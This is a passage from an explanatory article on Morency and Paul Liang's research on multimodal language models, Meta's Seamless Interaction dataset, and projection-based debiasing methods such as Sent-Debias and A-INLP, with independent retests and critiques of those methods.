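A small language model given the transcript but no video answered 64.6% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. LongVA, a video model of similar size, scored 65.4% with both transcript and frames, which was not a significant improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, scored 79.2% from silent frames alone. Either the words and the pictures often contain the same clues, or a model can guess some of the answers from their wording. The experiment left out the sound, which most of the open models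 couldn't process, so it couldn't show what tone of voice adds.

Mathur and colleagues also asked ten models to describe what was happening in 50 of the videos, and paid people to rate the descriptions out of 30. Models that did well on the multiple-choice questions did not always describe scenes well. Qwen2.5-Omni answered 68.4% of the questions correctly, but its general descriptions scored only 14.8, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's scored 26.1. The researchers found that models could also rate the descriptions. Their ratings tracked people's but were higher, and Gemini gave its own descriptions 29.96 out of 30.

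### Measuring what each modality contributes

Paul Pu Liang studied how much information each modality contributes and how much comes only from combining them. His curriculum vitae lists a master's at Carnegie Mellon in 2018, with a thesis on human multimodal language, and a doctorate from 2018 to 2024, co-advised by Morency and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. He also led the two papers on social bias in language models.

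His main tool for this is information decomposition, the subject of a 2023 paper with Morency, Salakhutdinov and others. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two modalities and $Y$ the thing to predict. The information $I$ that the modalities together give about $Y$, measured in bits, has four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which either modality could supply. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information unique to each modality. $S$ is synergy, the information that appears only when a model uses both.

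Irony gives a simple example of pure synergy. Suppose reviewers praise or insult a film, either sincerely or ironically, and all four cases are equally common. Sincere praise and ironic insults mean that they liked it; the other two mean that they didn't. Neither the words nor the tone alone gives any information about the verdict, since half of those who praise the film disliked it, as did half of those who are sincere. Together the words and tone determine the verdict, so $S$ is 1 bit and the other parts are 0. Adding separate scores for words and tone would fail on such data, but multiplying the two, as in tensor fusion, would work.

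The four parts are harder to measure in real data because they aren't directly observable. Researchers can use standard information theory to measure what $X_1$ gives alone ($R + U_1$), what $X_2$ gives alone ($R + U_2$) and what both give together. That makes three equations for four unknowns, so they have to add a definition of one of the parts, and their answer depends partly on the definition they choose.

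Liang's other main contribution was a set of benchmarks that compare methods across many kinds of data, since a method that suits film reviews may not suit medical records or robot sensors. He led MultiBench (2021), its software toolkit, and HEMM (2024), which evaluates large pretrained multimodal models, all with Morency as a co-author. His thesis, *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024), brings together his work on measuring interactions and on building models that generalise across many modalities and tasks. It won a distinguished dissertation award from Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. Liang became an assistant professor at MIT in 2024 and, according to MIT Media Lab's *Paul Pu Liang*, founded its Multisensory Intelligence research group.

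### Seamless Interaction

Morency's largest dataset comes from Meta. *Seamless Interaction* (Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,065 hours of conversations between pairs of people, with 4,284 participants. That is nearly 60 times as long as CMU-MOSEI, and both people are on camera. The team recorded the conversations in ten American cities between June 2024 and May 2025, over 95% of the time with both people in the same room.

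Each pair spent an hour working through a series of prompts, with two to ten minutes for each. For one prompt, a participant describes a time when someone criticised them unfairly. About two-thirds of the material shows ordinary people, and in roughly half of that, the participants were friends, relatives or others who already knew each other. In the remaining third, actors improvised behaviour that is rare in a laboratory or would be unethical to provoke, such as bullying.

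The detailed labels cover only 4.7 hours, about 0.1% of the recordings. Annotators described 5,137 notable moments, such as a yawn that offends the other person, and what the participants seemed to feel and why. In 751 cases the participants also described their own feelings, which researchers can compare with an observer's guess. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the interactions still have timing errors or the wrong prompt attached.

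Meta used the recordings to train models that animate an on-screen character. The main model takes the audio of both speakers and generates facial expressions and gestures, including a listener's smiles and the kind of nods that Morency had taught a robot to recognise at MIT. A variant also responds to the other person's movements on video. Meta presents the models on its *Seamless Interaction* page as a step towards more expressive and human-like AI systems.

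The paper lists Morency, one of its two corresponding authors, under Meta alone and gives a Meta email address for him. Its more than 80 authors are in alphabetical order, so readers can't judge how much he contributed from his place in the list. He also worked with Meta researchers on *AV-Flow*, an early 2025 preprint about turning text into a talking character. But he doesn't seem to have left the university, since *Social Caption*, from January 2026, gives only his Carnegie Mellon affiliation. RankDBLP, which compiles publication records, lists two other 2026 preprints by him, one with the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal and one with Victoria Lin and Eli Ben-Michael, his co-authors on earlier studies of the causal effects of language.

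Participants in the Meta project gave informed consent and received payment. The organisers told them not to mention names, addresses or other private details, and a moderator watched every session and marked any slips for deletion. Meta then screened all 14,000 hours of raw footage. People reviewed random 30-second clips, a language model checked the transcripts, and another model checked the video. If any of these checks flagged sensitive material, Meta removed the whole interaction, discarding several hundred hours in total. Meta also adds an invisible watermark to the video and audio that its models generate, so that software can identify them as artificial.

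The screening thoroughly covers what participants say, but it can't make them anonymous, because the dataset consists of 4K recordings of their faces, voices and movements. The SimSensei team dealt with a similar problem by withholding the video and sharing only measurements of the face. That wouldn't suit a project meant to generate lifelike video, so participants' protection depends largely on their consent and on how others use the recordings they download.

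## How he came to study social bias, and what the two papers found

Paul Liang led both papers on social bias that Morency co-wrote, and Salakhutdinov was a co-author of both. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to remove stereotypes from sentence encoders, the models that turn a sentence into an embedding. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied bias in models that generate text.

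Both papers used thousands of natural sentences, some of them from POM, a corpus of video reviews by 1,000 speakers. Morency had introduced POM in 2014 with Sunghyun Park and others, in a study of what makes a speaker persuasive. Yao Chong Lim, a co-author of the 2020 paper, had worked with Thomas Manzini in 2019 on removing racial and other stereotypes from word embeddings.

Neither paper gives Morency's personal reasons for studying social bias. The reason he and his co-authors give is that hospitals, courts and social scientists had begun to use language software, which can reproduce the stereotypes in its training text. They focus on representational bias, meaning stereotyped or demeaning treatment of a group in a model's representations or output.

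### Sent-Debias

In the sentence encoder BERT, embeddings for "science" and "technology" were closer to "man", and those for "literature" and "art" were closer to "woman". Training such an encoder took several weeks on hundreds of machines, so retraining it each time someone found a new bias was impractical. Liang and his co-authors therefore chose post-hoc debiasing, which corrects the output of a finished model. Their method, Sent-Debias, extends Hard-Debias, which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues designed for single words in 2016.

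The method starts from pairs of words that differ only in gender, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother". For religion, it uses triplets such as "synagogue", "church" and "mosque". A program finds these words in natural sentences and swaps them. One sentence from POM, for instance, yields "and his family is, like, incredibly confused" and "and her family is, like, incredibly confused". The other sentences come from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit and the television series *Friends*.

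The encoder turns both versions into embeddings. Since only the gender differs within a pair, the difference between the two embeddings should mostly reflect gender. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, then finds the few directions along which these differences are largest, and those directions form the bias subspace. (The printed equation subtracts the average of all the sentences of one gender, which would remove the very difference the method needs, so it is probably a slip.)

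To debias a new sentence with embedding $\mathbf{h}$, the program measures how far $\mathbf{h}$ extends along each of the $k$ bias directions $\mathbf{v}_j$ and subtracts that part:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}_j \rangle \mathbf{v}_j$$

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the single bias direction were (0.6, 0.8). A sentence with embedding (2, 1) extends 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 units in that direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the bias direction.

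Sent-Debias removes gender even from sentences like "she gave birth to me", where gender is part of the meaning, because no list can cover every gendered sentence. Ideally, it would remove gender only from sentences that ought to be neutral, such as "I am a doctor".

### What the tests measured

The researchers measured gender bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). It puts words into simple sentences and compares their embeddings. For a word $w$, such as "office", and sets of male words $M$ and female words $F$, it computes

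$$s(w) = \overline{\cos}(w, M) - \overline{\cos}(w, F)$$

where $\overline{\cos}$ is the word's average cosine, a measure of similarity, with the words in a set. The effect size is the average $s$ for one topic (say, careers) minus the average for another (family), divided by the standard deviation. A positive number indicates the familiar stereotype, a negative number its reverse, and 0 no measured bias.

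| Test on BERT | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Career or family, first names | +0.477 | −0.096 |
| Career or family, words like "he" and "she" | +0.108 | −0.437 |
| Maths or arts, words like "he" and "she" | +0.253 | +0.194 |
| Maths or arts, first names | +0.254 | +0.194 |
| Science or arts, words like "he" and "she" | +0.399 | −0.075 |
| Science or arts, first names | +0.636 | +0.540 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 0.354 | 0.256 |

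Five of the six scores moved closer to zero, and the average fell by 28%. In the sixth test, the bias reversed direction and quadrupled. Template sentences such as "This is a woman" had already brought the average down to 0.298, so the natural sentences account for a little under half of the improvement.

BERT usually needs further training for a particular task, and the results of debiasing were less consistent after that training. When BERT had been trained to judge grammar, for example, debiasing made four of the six scores worse. Liang and colleagues also had to estimate the bias subspace again for each task.

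Debiasing lowered BERT's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 92.7% to 89.1%, which means about 50% more errors. The researchers suggest that the labels in such datasets correlate with gender, so debiasing removes a clue that is useful but unfair. Accuracy on a question-answering task fell less, from 91.3% to 90.6%.

The evidence on religion is weaker because of the measure used, MAC, which Manzini and colleagues had introduced. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), Bommasani and Stanford's Percy Liang object that MAC adds up a word's associations with different groups instead of comparing them. If "scientist" has a similarity of 0.9 to "man" and 0.1 to "woman", the sum is 1.0, the same as if both were 0.5. The score therefore can't distinguish strong bias from none, so the reported improvement on religion for BERT, from 0.035 to 0.379 on a scale where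 1 is ideal, shows little.

### Local and global bias

A model that writes text can be biased in ways that comparing embeddings doesn't reveal. The 2021 paper distinguishes local bias, in the choice of the next word, from global bias, in the meaning of a whole sentence.

To test for local bias, the researchers change the group in an unfinished sentence and compare the model's predictions. If $c^{(1)}$ is "He worked as a" and $c^{(2)}$ is "She worked as a", the model is locally biased when

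$$p(w \mid c^{(1)}) \neq p(w \mid c^{(2)})$$

for the next word $w$, for instance because "doctor" is likelier after "he". For global bias, the model finishes both sentences and a separate classifier scores each result for its tone and for how much respect it shows. A model might complete one sentence with "being strong and assertive" and the other with "being quiet and shy". Neither phrase contains an insult, but together they repeat a stereotype.

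Making all predictions equal would be easy if the text didn't have to make sense. In the sentence "The man performing surgery on a patient is a", the words "man" and "surgery" both make "doctor" likely. A good method removes the influence of "man" and keeps that of "surgery". Liang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the model still predicted the correct next word in natural sentences.

### How A-INLP works

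Their method, A-INLP, adapts iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020. INLP trains a simple classifier to predict gender from an embedding, then removes the directions the classifier used. It repeats this with new classifiers, since a second one may find gender information that the first missed.

A-INLP applies the resulting projection $P$ each time the model chooses a word. A language model represents the text so far as an embedding $f(c)$ and each possible next word as an embedding $e(w)$, and favours words whose embeddings match the text. The debiased prediction is

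$$\hat{p}(w \mid c) = \frac{\exp\left(e(w)^{\top} P f(c)\right)}{\sum_{w'} \exp\left(e(w')^{\top} P f(c)\right)}$$

Using this prediction for every word would damage the writing, so A-INLP mixes it with the model's original prediction $p^*$:

$$p(w \mid c) = \alpha\,\hat{p}(w \mid c) + (1 - \alpha)\,p^*(w \mid c)$$

The weight $\alpha$ can be fixed in advance or computed afresh for each word. In the second case, the program looks at the likeliest next words and picks out those that lie far along the bias directions. For gender, the list of such words included "captain", "president", "midwife" and "diva". If $q(w)$ is the bias score of a word, then

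$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_w p^*(w \mid c)\, q(w)}{\sum_w p^*(w \mid c)}$$

where both sums cover only those sensitive words. Suppose there are two, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 and bias scores 0.8 and 0.4. The weight is then (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.28 / 0.4 = 0.7. If debiasing would lower the first word's probability from 0.3 to 0.2, its final probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.23.

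Liang and his co-authors wanted the formula to give a larger weight when more of the likely words were sensitive. But it divides by the sensitive words' own probability, which cancels that effect. Two words with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 would also give 0.7, provided they were still among the most likely candidates. The weight measures how biased the sensitive words are on average, not how likely the model is to use one.

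The method also depends on the classifier that detects group information. The best version correctly classified 88.0% of simple template sentences but only 63.7% of natural ones. Projection can't reliably remove information that the classifier misses.

### Results on GPT-2

The researchers tested A-INLP on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One benchmark was StereoSet, which gives a model a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped way to complete a sentence. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates the stereotyped completion as more likely, so 50 is neutral. A language score measures how often the model rates a meaningful completion as more likely than a nonsensical one.

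| Religion, StereoSet | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 58.02 | 88.46 |
| INLP, first setting | 55.91 | 82.83 |
| A-INLP, first setting | 54.57 | 89.13 |
| INLP, second setting | 50.16 | 86.64 |
| A-INLP, second setting | 49.98 | 88.55 |

The near-perfect 49.98 comes from the better of two training settings, where plain INLP did almost as well. A-INLP's main advantage is that, unlike INLP, it didn't lower the language score.

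Human judges noticed a smaller difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the fairness of GPT-2's sentences about religious groups at 3.93 and those of A-INLP at 4.00, while clarity fell from 4.97 to 4.93. The effect was larger when the researchers compared sentences that differed only in the group named at the start, where the gap in fairness fell from 0.74 to 0.59. This second measure is closer to the aim of A-INLP, since the method tries to make the model treat groups equally and doesn't stop it from being unpleasant about all of them.

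Individual sentences show that debiasing could remove a stereotype but also produce odd text. GPT-2 described a Muslim as known for "extremist activities and acts of terrorism", whereas the debiased version praised the person's fluent speech and beautiful writing. The debiased version also described a Jewish person as a gardener who loved "floral essences of fermented soy flavour and alcohol".

Liang and colleagues warn that A-INLP removes only some of the bias and doesn't guarantee a model's safety in real use. They add that their definitions largely reflect one perception of bias, which may not suit other cultures or periods. The 2020 paper similarly warns that further training can bring bias back. Morency shares these positions as a co-author. They concern how far to trust particular tools, and neither paper sets out his views on AI governance or the wider risks of AI.

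### Does projection remove bias or hide it?

Before either paper appeared, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had objected in *Lipstick on a Pig* that projection mostly conceals bias. They tested Hard-Debias, the method that Sent-Debias extends, on word embeddings. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Subtracting one direction barely changes the distances between most words, so words with the same gender stereotype stay close together.

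To measure this, Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias and had a program sort their debiased embeddings into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words, and it correctly predicted the original bias of 88.9% of 4,000 other words, down from 98.3% before debiasing.

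For example, a program that screens job applications could learn to prefer men without ever seeing "he" or "she", by picking up on other words that usually go with men.

The experiments used word embeddings, so they don't prove that Sent-Debias fails in the same way. But Sent-Debias uses the same operation, and Liang and colleagues cite the critique and accept that their tests can detect bias but can't show its absence. INLP, which Gonen and Goldberg helped invent, partly answers the objection by removing directions until a linear classifier, which draws a straight boundary, can no longer find gender. It protects only against linear classifiers, though, and the one in *Lipstick on a Pig* could draw a curved boundary.

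### Independent retests

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) compared Sent-Debias with four other methods. Sent-Debias reduced average gender bias in BERT from 0.620 to 0.434, a 30% drop, close to the original 28%. As in the original study, the result on the career-and-family test got worse.

The difference in scores before debiasing is harder to explain. Both teams used the same version of BERT and the same six kinds of test, but Meade and colleagues measured an average bias of 0.620, where Liang and colleagues had measured 0.354. Details of the measurement therefore changed the score by more than debiasing did.

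Other results were worse. Average racial bias in BERT hardly changed (0.620 to 0.612). In GPT-2, gender bias by the same measure rose from 0.113 to 0.251, although SEAT had found no significant gender bias before debiasing. Debiasing also more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 30.2 to 65.5.

That damage makes bias scores hard to interpret. A model that picks its answers at random gets a perfect 50 on StereoSet, as Meade and colleagues point out, so a score can improve just because the model has become worse at language. Sent-Debias lowered GPT-2's gender score on StereoSet from 62.65 to 56.05, but some of that drop may reflect the loss of language ability. On BERT, where perplexity barely changed, the score improved by less than one point.

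Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, repeated the test on four sizes of GPT-2. They reported a perplexity in the hundreds of billions for the smallest debiased model, which suggests a fault in the set-up. Debiasing did little harm to the two largest versions, but it didn't help much either. Their stereotype scores went from 52.08 to 54 and from 55.10 to 54.9.

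### Projection on newer models

In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied Sent-Debias to Aya-expanse-8B, a multilingual language model. They measured how far its preferences were from an even split between stereotyped and other sentences. When they used a bias subspace from English text, the gap shrank from 14.17 points to 11.39 in English but hardly changed in German (11.39 to 11.67) or Dutch (16.1 to 16.11).

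Peng and colleagues then trained a second network to map sentences with the same meaning in different languages to nearby points, and applied Sent-Debias to the resulting embeddings. The gap fell to 6.94 in German and 7.78 in Dutch. Subtraction seems to work better when the embeddings are better organised, but each test set had only 40 sentence pairs.

INLP has also had mixed results. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* that it improved Llama-2's gender score on StereoSet from 70.60 to 63.97, but left the score on CrowS-Pairs, a similar benchmark, at about 60.3. They tested plain INLP, not Morency and Liang's version.

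*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested language models in simulated hiring. Realistic details, such as a company's name and culture, could create gaps of up to 12% in interview rates between racial or gender groups. Instructions to avoid bias failed under these conditions. The researchers then found directions inside the models that correlated with race and gender, and neutralised them while the models were running. This reduced the gaps to under 1% in most cases and always below 2.5%, with little loss of performance.

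Like Sent-Debias and A-INLP, the technique relies on the idea that a model represents a social attribute along a few directions, which a program can edit without retraining the model. It avoids a weakness of the earlier tests by measuring the model's decisions instead of associations between words. Prompts are easier to use, but *Bias after Prompting* (2025) likewise found no prompting strategy that worked consistently across models.

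Researchers are still working on the problem that Gonen and Goldberg identified. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents a method for removing information that a linear projection would miss, and checks whether classifiers can still recover a person's gender afterward. One test used BERT's embeddings of short biographies, with the aim of removing each person's gender but keeping their profession. At about the same level of erasure, accuracy in predicting professions was 13 to 18 percentage points higher with this method than with competing ones.
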